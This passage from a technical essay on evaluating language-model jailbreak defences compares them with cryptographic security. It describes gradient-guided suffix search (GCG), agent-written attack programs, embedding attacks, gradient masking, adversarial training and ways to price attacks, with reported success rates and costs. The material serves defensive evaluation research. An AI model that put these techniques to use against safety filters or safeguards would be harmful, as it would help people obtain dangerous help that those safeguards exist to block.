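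For a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, one gradient computation gives 640,000 such estimates. They are rough because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The program therefore shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, draws 512 swaps from the shortlist at random, computes the true loss for each and keeps the best. It repeats this 500 times. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version that replaces the gradient with a low-compute estimate from the model's internal states but still makes the final choice by the true loss.

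There are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $2^{299}$, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG uses feedback to narrow the search and tests $500 \times 512 = 256{,}000$ of them, or about $2^{18}$. The ratio of these numbers, about $2^{281}$, can't tell us how much faster the attack is than guessing, because that also depends on how many of the possible suffixes would work, which nobody knows.

Trying all $2^{128}$ AES keys is certain to find the right one, but GCG can use all 256,000 of its trials without finding a working attack. In tests that targeted one harmful request at a time and counted any answer that made a reasonable attempt to comply, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests against Llama 2.

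In the same study, the researchers also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests together, and it worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Working suffixes therefore probably existed for many of the requests on which the separate searches had failed. A defence tested only with separate searches would have looked considerably stronger than it was.

Small details of the search can matter just as much. An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost the same as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. With the same number of trials, AutoPrompt got Llama 2 to output 3% of the target sentences exactly, compared with 57% for GCG.

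### Gradients and other ways of searching

Attackers on language models can therefore follow gradients to a jailbreak when they work with embeddings, but in text the gradient is only a rough guide. In their 2025 paper on simpler objectives, Schwinn and colleagues note that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, and that automated attacks usually succeed well under 100% of the time, even against undefended models.

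Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when choosing attacks to test 12 defences. They called gradient-based attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommended reinforcement learning, search and human attackers instead. In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes attack texts, receives a score for each, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring proposals more likely. This attack fully broke circuit breakers. More than 500 human attackers took part in the study. On a subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time.

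Gradients still had some use in these tests. Against RPO, a defence that adds specially optimised text to the prompt, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Reinforcement learning and search also depend on knowing that one failed attempt was better than another. Human attackers use similar clues, such as a partial answer or an objection to a particular phrase. So the contrast with a cipher remains even without gradients, as long as the attacker can see some difference between failures.

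Gradient attacks have also improved since 2023. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a search which always takes the best immediate swap can get stuck on a poor suffix, and adds randomness to the choice of swap. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) starts many short searches and continues the promising ones. Other papers have changed the target answer, the starting suffix or where the extra tokens go.

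The largest improvement came from giving this work to AI agents. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 published attacks. The agents wrote new attack programs, tested them under a fixed computing budget, and used the results to write better ones. Their first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published attack got the filter to pass 47.5%, and the agents' best attack got it to pass 80%.

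In a second test, the agents had to make small models output ten random tokens. Like extracting a hidden key, this goal needs no judge and is known to be achievable, since the 15-token suffix could in principle contain the ten tokens and an instruction to repeat them. The researchers then used the resulting programs on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best program made the model output the word "Hacked" in all 50 trials, while the best published attack had a success rate of 82% after careful tuning.

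The winning program was developed from a method that starts with continuous mixtures of tokens and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. In the 2023 comparison, two programs that searched continuously and then converted the result back to text had failed completely. Given the winning program's success, their failure was only weak evidence about the approach in general.

*Claudini* shows that researchers had left a lot of room for improvement in the standard attacks, and that agents can make much of that improvement without a fundamentally new idea. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning published methods. The paper does not show that gradients are now the best way to attack text, because it compared its attacks with other automated attacks on the same budget and included neither reinforcement learning nor people. Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta-SecAlign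 96% of the time with their search attack, though in a different test.

The agents needed those methods as a starting point. On one of the small models, Claude's best program reached a loss of 0.12 when Claude started with the full library, but only 2.12 when it started with GCG and internet access. Organisers of a public attack round should therefore maintain a library of working attack code, which would also help human attackers. *Claudini* argues that a defence has no credible claim to robustness if it fails against attacks developed by agents. That seems a reasonable minimum standard for defences whose weights are available, since an agent can adapt the attack to each defence without taking months of an expert's time.

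### Continuous attacks in a public round

If a developer publishes a model's weights, any safety claim about the model should either cover embedding attacks or openly exclude them. The possibility that an attacker might retrain the model instead seems a weak reason to exclude them, because *Soft Prompt Threats* found that the embedding attack on Llama 2 was more successful than retraining and took less compute. A defence would have to stop both to give much protection against an attacker who has the weights.

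When the weights are private, an embedding attack is useful mainly as a check on the test. *Soft Prompt Threats* found that a model under embedding attack can help to write jailbreaks in ordinary language, so the two threats are not completely separate. Still, a successful embedding attack on a private model would not by itself refute a claim that the model resists text attacks. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that an attack on an image classifier outside the defence's stated limits may be useful research but does not break the defence.

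Embedding attacks may also help organisers with many candidate defences choose which to examine first. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) examined whether quick tests could predict how models would fare against a large set of compute-intensive attacks. Embedding attacks and plain harmful requests both predicted this well, with a linear correlation of up to 0.87 and a rank correlation of up to 0.94, using about a thousandth of the compute. Such tests would be a poor basis for a final verdict, because a defence that happens to disrupt embedding attacks could look much better than it is.

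An unlimited attack is expected to reach a 100% success rate, so that rate is of little use for comparing two defences. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how far the attacker had to change the input. For embeddings, a round could report how the success rate rises with the size of the change or the number of steps. This would help show whether a defence had made the attack harder, although distances between embeddings have no obvious meaning for a user.

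A very low success rate under an unlimited attack needs to be explained. The defence may have removed the harmful knowledge, but more often the attacker has chosen poor settings or the gradients are misleading.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that would succeed. For example, suppose a model answers a request if the linear score $s$ from earlier is above 0, and a harmful request has a score of $-1$. An attacker who can raise the score by 2 will succeed.

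Now suppose that the developer converts the score to a probability with the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1000 s}}$$

and has the model answer if $p$ is above one half. The model makes exactly the same decisions as before. But at $s = -1$, the gradient of $p$ is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. An attack that follows this gradient will never move, and a careless tester will report a success rate of 0%. An attacker who notices the problem can follow the gradient of $s$ instead and will succeed as easily as before.

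Developers can mask gradients by accident, for instance by rounding numbers inside the model, adding randomness, or adding a step that rewrites the input before it reaches the model. Carlini and colleagues list many warning signs from years of broken image defences, of which the following are the most useful for embedding attacks.

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| An unlimited attack fails on many requests | Whether the same attack works on the model without the defence |
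| Allowing larger changes lowers the success rate | Other step sizes and other rules for updating the embeddings |
| Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate | Whether the rate levels off after more steps |
| One large step works better than many small ones | Whether the loss falls steadily during the attack |
| Random changes or attacks without gradients succeed where gradients fail | Gradients estimated from the model's outputs |
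| Attacks developed on an undefended copy work better than direct attacks | The gradients of any part that the defence added |
| The attack fails against a defence that uses randomness | Whether it works with the random choices fixed, then averaged over several draws |

If part of the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can often replace that part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient and use the real defence for everything else. For example, a step that removes noise usually leaves the input nearly unchanged, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step were absent.

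The circuit breaker re-test shows how ordinary these problems can be. According to *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, the original embedding attack was very sensitive to its step size. It also started from a row of embeddings for the letter "x", and the model would sometimes produce the required opening and then continue with more x's. In those cases the attack met its mathematical goal but produced nothing harmful. Reading a few outputs would have immediately revealed this failure, which the loss alone did not show.

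Not all of these checks work for attacks on tokens. With images, gradient-free attacks should almost never beat gradient-based ones, so testers have good reason to suspect gradient masking when they do. With text, human attackers and reinforcement learning often beat GCG, a gradient-based attack, even when nothing is wrong with the gradients. The comparison is therefore useful for text only if the gradient-based attack did well on the undefended model and much worse on the defended one, while the other attacks did about as well on both.

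The expectation that unlimited attacks succeed is also less reliable for text. Schwinn and colleagues observe that attackers on language models can already write whatever they like, yet automated text attacks often fail without a lot of human work. A failed text attack is therefore weak evidence of masking. Testers need the embedding attack for this check, and someone must have the weights to run it. If the developer will not publish them, the organisers could ask a trusted tester to run the attack privately.

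Carlini and colleagues warn that even a useless defence could pass every check on their list. But the checks take little effort compared with the attack phase of a round, so the organisers could require developers to complete most of them before submitting a defence.

### Training against continuous attacks

Developers can also use continuous attacks to strengthen a model. In adversarial training, a program attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack stops working. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier and cut its error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that rate between 86% and 91%, which is consistent with random changes mostly cancelling out.

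Their attack took only one step, and a model can learn to resist one-step attacks by masking its gradients. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimises new attacks throughout training. Even then, it protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Running GCG for every training example would be far too slow, so developers attack the embeddings instead. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, describe several methods of this type. In continuous adversarial training, or CAT, the program takes a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. It first looks for a change $\delta$ to the embeddings, within a size limit, that makes the harmful answer more likely. It then adjusts the weights to lower

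$$L = \log p(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta) - \log p(y \mid x + \delta),$$

which makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer, even under attack. Another part of the training rewards normal answers to harmless requests, and serves the same purpose as the retain set for circuit breakers. A later method, MixAT, adds some attacks in ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues changed how the program combines the losses from different examples. CAT takes a plain average, which can hide a few requests on which the model is still easy to attack. Their method, WARDEN, instead minimises a quantity whose main part is

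$$c \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i / c}\right).$$

This is close to the average when $c$ is large, but the largest losses dominate when $c$ is small. For two examples with losses of 0 and 4, the average is 2, while the formula gives about 3.3 when $c = 1$, and the harder example gets 98% of the weight in training. The program adjusts $c$ during training.

The researchers tested four small models with plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Zephyr-7B, the average attack success rate was 85.6% without a defence, 7.5% after they retrained it with CAT and 3.9% with WARDEN. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN cut the rate from 10% to 5.6%. These results suggest that resistance to small changes in embeddings carries over to text to a useful degree, even though the attacks used in training don't correspond to any text.

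The method can also make a model refuse too much. One version of WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate on Llama 3 to zero, but the model answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. Combining WARDEN with MixAT gave a better balance, with an attack success rate of 1.25% and slightly better average scores on the usefulness tests than MixAT alone.

The evidence for low success rates is limited. Each attack covered only 40 harmful requests, so a single success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Even if an attack fails on all 40, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. All four were standard text attacks, and none was designed against WARDEN. Reinforcement learning or experienced human attackers might do much better.

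In a public round, attackers should use methods that differ from the one used in training, and should also run an embedding attack with no limit on the size of the changes. That attack would probably succeed, since the training covers only small changes. If it failed on most requests, the organisers should check for masked gradients before crediting the defence.

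## Setting an attack budget without a security parameter

Almost any defence will survive five minutes of attack, so a public attack round has to set how much effort attackers may use. Cryptographers can take this figure from the design, because the key length they choose also determines roughly how much work a break should take. Developers of language models have no equivalent parameter, so they have to set the budget another way.

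### How key length sets the price of an attack

A security parameter is a number, such as key length, that a designer can raise to make attacks require far more computation while adding little work for honest users. In a typical scheme, an honest user's work grows polynomially in the parameter $n$, for example as $n^2$, while the work of the best known attack grows exponentially, for example as $2^n$. Raising $n$ from 128 to 256 would then multiply the honest user's work by 4 and the attacker's by $2^{128}$.

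AES does even better. It runs for 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on the key size (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026), so moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key adds about 40% to the user's work per block. NIST estimates that the same change increases the attacker's search for the key from $2^{143}$ gates (elementary logic operations on bits) to $2^{272}$, a factor of $2^{129}$.

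Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, use "concrete security" to mean the computation an attacker needs for a given chance of success. Changing the security parameter, such as key length, can raise or lower it. In the 1990s the US government let companies export encryption products only with short keys, which made designs that were sound in theory weak in practice.

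Exact figures are hard to give for quantum-resistant schemes because nobody has yet built the quantum computers they are meant to resist. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of its original call for such schemes, therefore sets five broad categories and ties each to a well-studied cipher or hash function. A hash function condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and a collision is a pair of messages with the same fingerprint.

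| Category | An attack must take at least as much computation as | NIST's estimate in classical gates |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Finding a 128-bit AES key | $2^{143}$ |
| 2 | Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function | $2^{146}$ |
| 3 | Finding a 192-bit AES key | $2^{207}$ |
| 4 | Finding a collision in a 384-bit hash function | $2^{210}$ |
| 5 | Finding a 256-bit AES key | $2^{272}$ |

The first figure is larger than $2^{128}$ because testing a single key takes about $2^{15}$ gates. A scheme belongs in a category only if every attack on it meets the threshold by every measure that NIST considers relevant. NIST also recommended that each team submit at least one parameter set well above category 3, to show that the scheme could scale up.

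*Update on category 1 security* (Perlner, 2020), written on behalf of NIST's team, used the price of bitcoin-mining equipment to estimate that $2^{143}$ bit operations would cost about $2^{64}$ dollars, or 18 quintillion. Most of this would pay for energy, roughly as much as solar panels covering the Earth would collect in 500 years. Perlner thought the attack was 6 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond what a nation state could afford.

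Even cryptographers disagree about how to measure the resources an attack needs. Many attacks need enormous memory, and a count of gates leaves out the work of moving data around. In the replies to Perlner's post, Kirk Fleming listed estimates for one parameter set of the encryption scheme Classic McEliece that ranged from about $2^{253}$ to $2^{280}$, depending on how memory is counted. These estimates fall on both sides of the category 5 threshold. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained that NIST still had no clear, stable definition of its measures four years into the competition.

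This makes it hard to decide which category a scheme belongs in, but it barely affects the scheme's users, since nobody could carry out an attack at either end of the range. A model defence has no such margin. If an attack estimated at $300 actually costs 1,000 times more, the defence might stop everyone except well-funded organisations, but if it costs less than estimated, a teenager might get through.

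### Repairing a halved exponent

The best argument for having a security parameter is that users can increase it after a serious attack. Grover's algorithm, which would run on a quantum computer, can search $N$ possibilities in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. According to slides by the British security agency NCSC (2024), it would find an AES-128 key with about $2^{64}$ quantum evaluations of the cipher, compared with $2^{127}$ ordinary ones, roughly halving the exponent. Users who worry about this can switch to AES-256, which brings the exponent back to about 128, and they know that this adds four rounds.

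Most AES-128 users probably don't need longer keys to protect against quantum attacks. NIST points out that Grover's algorithm must run as one long sequence of steps. Sharing the search among 100 quantum computers would make it only 10 times faster, so the total work would be 10 times greater. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda estimates that breaking AES-128 this way would take over $2^{78}$ times as much work as using a quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve schemes now in common use.

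After the attack that weakened HAWK-512, HAWK's designers also knew how much moving to HAWK-1024 would increase key and signature sizes. Straznickas and Weis estimate that HAWK-1024 still takes $2^{182}$ operations to break, which is above the category 1 threshold. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), the move increases the public key from 1,024 to 2,440 bytes and the signature from 555 to 1,221 bytes. The designers rejected this increase.

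The repair works only while the computation required by the best attack keeps growing steeply with the parameter. No practical increase in key size would have saved SIKE. For lattice schemes, this steep growth is an assumption that new work can undermine. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) presents algorithms for seven lattice families whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. It leaves concrete estimates to later work, so the effect on key sizes is unclear.

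### Why a model defence has no such parameter

A developer can make a model harder to attack, for instance with more safety training or a stricter filter. But there is no known rule for predicting how much more effort an attack will then take, and these changes may also make the model much worse for honest users.

Judson and Feigenbaum discuss the nearest equivalent to a security parameter in machine learning. In adversarial training, the developer chooses a number $\varepsilon$, the largest change to an input that the training should guard against. Raising $\varepsilon$ covers a strictly stronger attacker, but the model also learns to ignore small differences between inputs, including some that matter for the right answer, so it becomes less accurate. If the developer keeps raising $\varepsilon$, the model will resist attacks but eventually become too inaccurate to be of much use.

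Stacking filters seems more promising. If each filter missed one attack in ten, and their errors were independent, six filters would miss one attack in a million. If each also blocked 1% of honest requests, the six together would block about 6%. The number of filters would then act as a security parameter, because the attacker's difficulty would grow exponentially with it while the share of honest requests blocked would grow roughly in proportion.

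The assumption of independence is a problem because filters trained on similar examples tend to miss similar attacks, and an attacker can search for one input that passes all of them. Nasr and colleagues continued to get past detectors after combining several. Layers can still help a great deal. The most robust models on FAR.AI's leaderboard come from companies that spent more than a year improving layered safeguards. But those companies can't calculate how much security a seventh layer would add, the way a cryptographer can for another 64 bits of key.

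Without a parameter, organisers have to measure the cost of attacks by experiment. They can count computation, money, queries or expert hours.

### Counting computation

The closest thing to a gate count is the amount of arithmetic an attack needs. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that the usual measure, success rate after a fixed number of attempts, does not show large differences in effort. One step of GCG, a gradient-guided search over tokens, takes more than 100 passes through the model in their implementation, whereas one step of a template attack, which inserts the request into prewritten text that disguises it, takes a single response from the model.

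Their method charges $2NL$ floating-point operations for passing $L$ tokens through a model with $N$ weights, and about twice that for computing a gradient. The attack runs on each of $N_r$ requests until it succeeds or reaches a limit of $\lambda$ steps. If $c(t)$ is the cost of step $t$, and $t_i^*$ is the step at which request $i$ succeeds (or $\lambda$ if it never does), the average computation per request is

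$$\bar{C}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\ \sum_{t=1}^{\min(\lambda,\, t_i^*)} c(t).$$

Let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then. Plotting $\hat{R}$ against $\bar{C}$ as $\lambda$ increases gives a risk-compute curve. To summarise the curve in one number, Ehghaghi and colleagues take the computation at which the attack first reaches 50% success:

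$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\big\}.$$

Suppose an attack uses 100 units per step and is run on four requests. It succeeds on one at the first step, on another at the third, and never on the other two. After three steps, it has a success rate of 50% and has used $100 + 300 + 300 + 300 = 1{,}000$ units, an average of 250 per request, so $C_{@0.5}$ is 250. But the attack produced only two harmful answers, so each took 500 units. Reading $C_{@0.5}$ as the units needed per harmful answer therefore gives a figure that is too low by about a factor of two.

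The researchers applied this to Tulu 3, a family of open models with 8 billion weights whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model was not trained to refuse. Each later copy adds a stage, first training on example answers (SFT), then on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and finally on tasks with checkable results (RLVR). The table gives $C_{@0.5}$ on 200 HarmBench requests in TFLOPs (trillions of floating-point operations), with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

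| Training stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| SFT | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

The model was hardest to attack after the first stage, and further training made it easier. A developer who tests a model halfway through training but ships the final version could therefore publish a badly outdated claim. The choice of attack matters more, though. Reaching 50% on the final model took 503.6 TFLOPs with GCG and 25.7 with templates, about a twentieth of the computation. Since an attacker can use any method, a claim about the computation needed should be based only on the method that needs the least, just as the best known attack determines a cipher's category.

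For comparison with ciphers, 521 TFLOPs is about $5.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or $2^{49}$. Ehghaghi and colleagues used an L40S chip, which Nvidia rates at about 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed it would need about 1.4 seconds. Real attacks are much slower. A GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours, depending on the size of the model, or 54 to 180 seconds per request. If the chip rents for a dollar an hour, each request costs 1.5 to 5 cents.

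The gap between $2^{49}$ and $2^{143}$ is enormous, but it has no exact size, so the defence can't be said to fall short by a factor of $2^{94}$. The first figure counts floating-point operations and the second counts gates, and one floating-point operation takes many gates. In the discussion of Perlner's figures, Bernstein put a double-precision multiplication at around $2^{14}$ bit operations. Even at that rate, which is too high for the 16-bit arithmetic that language models generally use, the attack on Tulu 3 would take $2^{63}$ gates. The AES figure is also for the best attack that cryptographers have found in decades of trying, while the Tulu figure is for one standard attack that nobody had adapted to the model.

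Ehghaghi and colleagues write the entries marked "not reached" as infinity, but they stopped every attack after ten steps, so these entries mean only that the attack had not reached 50% by then. With 128 candidates per step, their GCG tested at most 1,280 suffixes per request, compared with 256,000 in the original version. GCG was at 31% and PAIR at 42%, so a longer run might well have reached 50%.

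These experiments also test two possible substitutes for a security parameter. One is model size. Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one with 14 times as many weights raised $C_{@0.5}$ by a factor of 20 for GCG, but only 2.8 for templates. Most of the increase for GCG comes from the extra computation that each pass through a larger model takes, which honest use requires too.

The other candidate is dedicated safety training. A version of Qwen3-4B with this training took 16% more computation to attack with templates and 43% more with PAIR than the original. It did worse than the original against GCG, which reached 50% success at 189 TFLOPs on the trained version but never reached 50% on the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language and so did little against strings of odd tokens. The computation needed for a template attack on the trained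 version also varied by a factor of about five between kinds of harm, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most. Someone concerned mainly with cybercrime would not see this difference in an average over all of HarmBench.

Counting operations gives a result that does not depend on current chips or prices. But it leaves out the work an attacker does away from the computer, including the thinking that goes into a good template.

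### Counting money

A budget in dollars can cover more kinds of effort, and people outside the field understand it. The most thorough attempt at one so far is the work behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks assembled from 67 building blocks, such as ways of framing a request or encoding its text. From over 100 million possible combinations, the testers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker on their team put together another 500.

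They tried these on four leading models with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so they started with 8 requests per domain and continued only with attacks that worked on at least half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on all 72.

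The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain.

An average of this kind can mislead, because ten near-copies of the same jailbreak count as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker who needs only one would expect to pay. Their imaginary attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and checks the promising ones on about 100. In outline, the expected cost is

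$$\text{cost} \approx \bar{c} \times \big[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\big] \times \frac{1}{u} \times d.$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of candidates that pass the first check, and $u$ is the share that pass both. The last factor, $d$, is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and grows as they become more alike, because finding one of ten similar jailbreaks is harder than finding one of ten scattered ones. For example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first check, and 1 in 40 passes both. If the attacker averages 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through 40 candidates, that makes 700 attempts, which cost $35. If $d$ is 2, the estimate doubles to $70.

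By this method, a universal jailbreak in four of the five domains cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the fifth domain, biology, the random search found none for either model.

The estimate depends heavily on how sensibly the attacker spends. Without the first check, the cost rises from $102 to $719 for chemical threats on Grok, and from $581 to about $6,200 for cyber threats on Gemini. FAR.AI calls a safeguard weak if breaking it costs less than $500 and strong if it costs more than $5,000. With the same jailbreaks, Gemini's cyber safeguards would therefore count as strong against a wasteful attacker and moderate against a careful one. Timm and colleagues found that such choices hardly change the order of the four models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar estimates.

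The formula would give an infinite cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard lists a lower bound instead, at 95% confidence. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using the same method would have to spend at least $14,200 in each domain. The bound is the same for biology on Grok and Gemini. It reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one safeguard, and a test with more candidates would have produced a higher bound.

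The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. Timm and colleagues left out all adaptive attacks, which use the model's response to one query to improve the next, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these attacks are the most likely to work on well-defended models. The result is useful to someone deciding whether to trust Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because it shows that a simple, common kind of attack failed, but it doesn't show that a determined attacker would need $14,200.

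The prices also exclude labour. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled people some time to build. Of the experienced attacker's 500 combinations, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone who knows what tends to work would therefore need far fewer attempts than the leaderboard's random search, and would pay correspondingly less for queries.

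### Counting queries and expert hours

A company that serves a model over the internet can count queries, limit them and close suspicious accounts, so the number of queries may matter more to an attacker than their price. NIST's criteria also include a query limit, allowing attackers on a signature scheme to have signatures on up to $2^{64}$ messages of their choice. This limit is generous to attackers, because no real signer would produce that many. A limit for a hosted model would have to be much closer to what the provider allows, and it would be meaningless for a model whose weights anyone can download.

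Expert hours measure human effort, which the other units miss. The successful human attacks on circuit breakers took about 14 minutes each, which is more informative than the negligible amount of computation they used. But an hour is not a standard unit, because some attackers are much better than others. The organisers could record each attacker's experience and report the results separately for beginners and experts. Even so, a public round may be unable to afford an hour of a leading expert's time.

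As the attack on HAWK showed, money spent on AI agents is starting to replace hours of expert work. If the same becomes true of attacks on model defences, a budget in dollars will cover most of what an attacker needs. The budget will also have to specify which agents are used, because a dollar buys more attack work every few months.

### Cost as a form of security

Researchers disagree about whether a defence should get credit for the amount of computation needed to break it. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers as much computation as they needed, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They accept that a defence may rest on computational difficulty, as ciphers do, but argue that one a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours should not count as having "true complexity-theoretic security".

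Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter the people who might realistically attack, rather than aim for perfect robustness. Real attackers have limited budgets and choose whatever gives the best return, so making attacks expensive can do as much good as making them fail.

Nasr and colleagues are right that a day on a cluster is nothing like a security margin. A thousand L40S chips running at full speed for 24 hours would perform about $2^{75}$ operations. That is 60 million times as many as the attack on Tulu 3 used, but still a tiny fraction of the number needed to find an AES key. A government or a large company could pay for this much computation today, and many others could in a few years. Model developers can't prepare for this by lengthening a key, as cipher designers would, and can only look for a better defence.

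However, most security outside cryptography works by making attacks take more time or money. People buy safes even though a good safe only delays a burglar. A safeguard that raises the price of a jailbreak from $58 to several thousand dollars will stop many people who would have misused the model on a whim, so it is worth having even if an intelligence agency could still get through. It helps most against fraud and other crimes committed for profit, and less against someone who wants to kill many people, since they are not looking for a return on their money.

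So a developer can reasonably claim that an attack is expensive, provided they state a price at a certain date and avoid cryptographic terms. Working out the price is harder than it looks, because the first person to find a jailbreak bears much of its cost. An attacker who pays $278 for a universal jailbreak and uses it 1,000 times pays about 28 cents per request, plus the small cost of running the queries. If the attacker posts it on a forum, everyone else pays nothing for the search. Finding one AES key, by contrast, does not make the next one easier to find. NIST lists a similar property as desirable for new schemes, namely that attacking many keys at once should bring no advantage.

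A provider can limit the damage by patching the model when a jailbreak becomes known, which forces attackers to search again. The relevant figure is then the cost of staying ahead of the patches for, say, a month. A developer who releases the weights cannot patch copies already downloaded, so attackers may need only one successful search.

Attackers can also run the optimisation on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which has 16 times as many weights. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further optimisation on the small model would probably not have helped much. The test covered only one pair of models and a brief attack, but it means that a developer cannot guarantee a minimum attack budget by making its own model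 expensive to query, because the attacker may need to query it only once per request.

AI that makes attacks easier to discover weakens model defences more than cryptographic schemes. Breaking a cryptographic scheme takes effort both to discover a method and to run it. AI reduced the effort of discovery for HAWK, but running the attack on the full-size scheme remains infeasible. A jailbreak takes almost no effort to run once someone has found it, so when AI cuts the effort of discovery tenfold, the protection falls by about the same factor.

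### Choosing the levels

No single budget follows from the design of a defence, so the organisers of a public attack round should set several and tie each one to a kind of attacker that the developer claims to stop. For one domain, such as biological weapons, the levels might look like this, though the amounts are only illustrations.

| Attacker | Access | Budget | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Chat window | One evening, no money | Jailbreaks already in circulation |
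| Determined individual | Paid queries | $1,000 and two weeks | Automated search with public tools and AI agents |
| Criminal or terrorist group | Paid queries and a full description of the defence | $100,000 and three months, including expert time | Anything that works through queries, including attacks adapted to the defence |
| State agency | The weights as well | As much as the organisers can raise | Anything, including attacks on embeddings |

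At the leaderboard's average prices, $1,000 would have paid for 17 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or three for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even the second level would separate strong models from weak ones. The $100,000 at the third level is roughly what Anthropic spent on breaking HAWK, and it seems reasonable for testing a safeguard meant to keep terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon.

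No public round can match the budget of a state. Organisers can partly compensate by giving attackers more access than real attackers would probably have, as cryptographers do. A developer might also decline to claim any protection against states. That would be more honest than making a claim nobody can check, and buyers would at least know the limits of the protection.

The rules for every level should specify which costs count. Failed attempts, computation on other models, and expert time at a stated hourly rate should all be included. Public tools can be counted as free, since a real attacker would not pay for them. The result should include the date and the names of any AI agents that took part. A two-year-old test will usually overstate what an attack costs today, so it would make sense to repeat the cheaper levels whenever a much better agent becomes available.

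Attackers should log their spending as they go so that the organisers can publish the whole curve of success rate against cost, not only the success rate at the end of each budget. The curve for the defence should combine all the attacks, taking the highest success rate any of them had reached at each level of spending. If the curve is still rising steeply when the money runs out, an attacker with a slightly larger budget would probably do better. If it has long been flat, more of the same attacks would probably add little, though a new kind of attack still might.

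A single figure can give the wrong ranking of two defences. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the two versions of Qwen3-4B with PAIR, the original model resisted better at low budgets and the one with extra safety training resisted better at high budgets. A developer worried about casual misuse would therefore have good reason to choose the original, while one worried about persistent attackers would have good reason to choose the version with extra training.

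## Running the attack phase: attackers, access and disclosure

After setting the budgets, the organisers of a public attack round have to decide who attacks, how much the attackers may know, what to publish, and what the developer may change after a break. The answers are simple in cryptography, where anyone may attack and both the design and the attacks are public. For language models, each of these answers has drawbacks, and contests held since 2024 give some idea of how serious they are.

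### Who attacks

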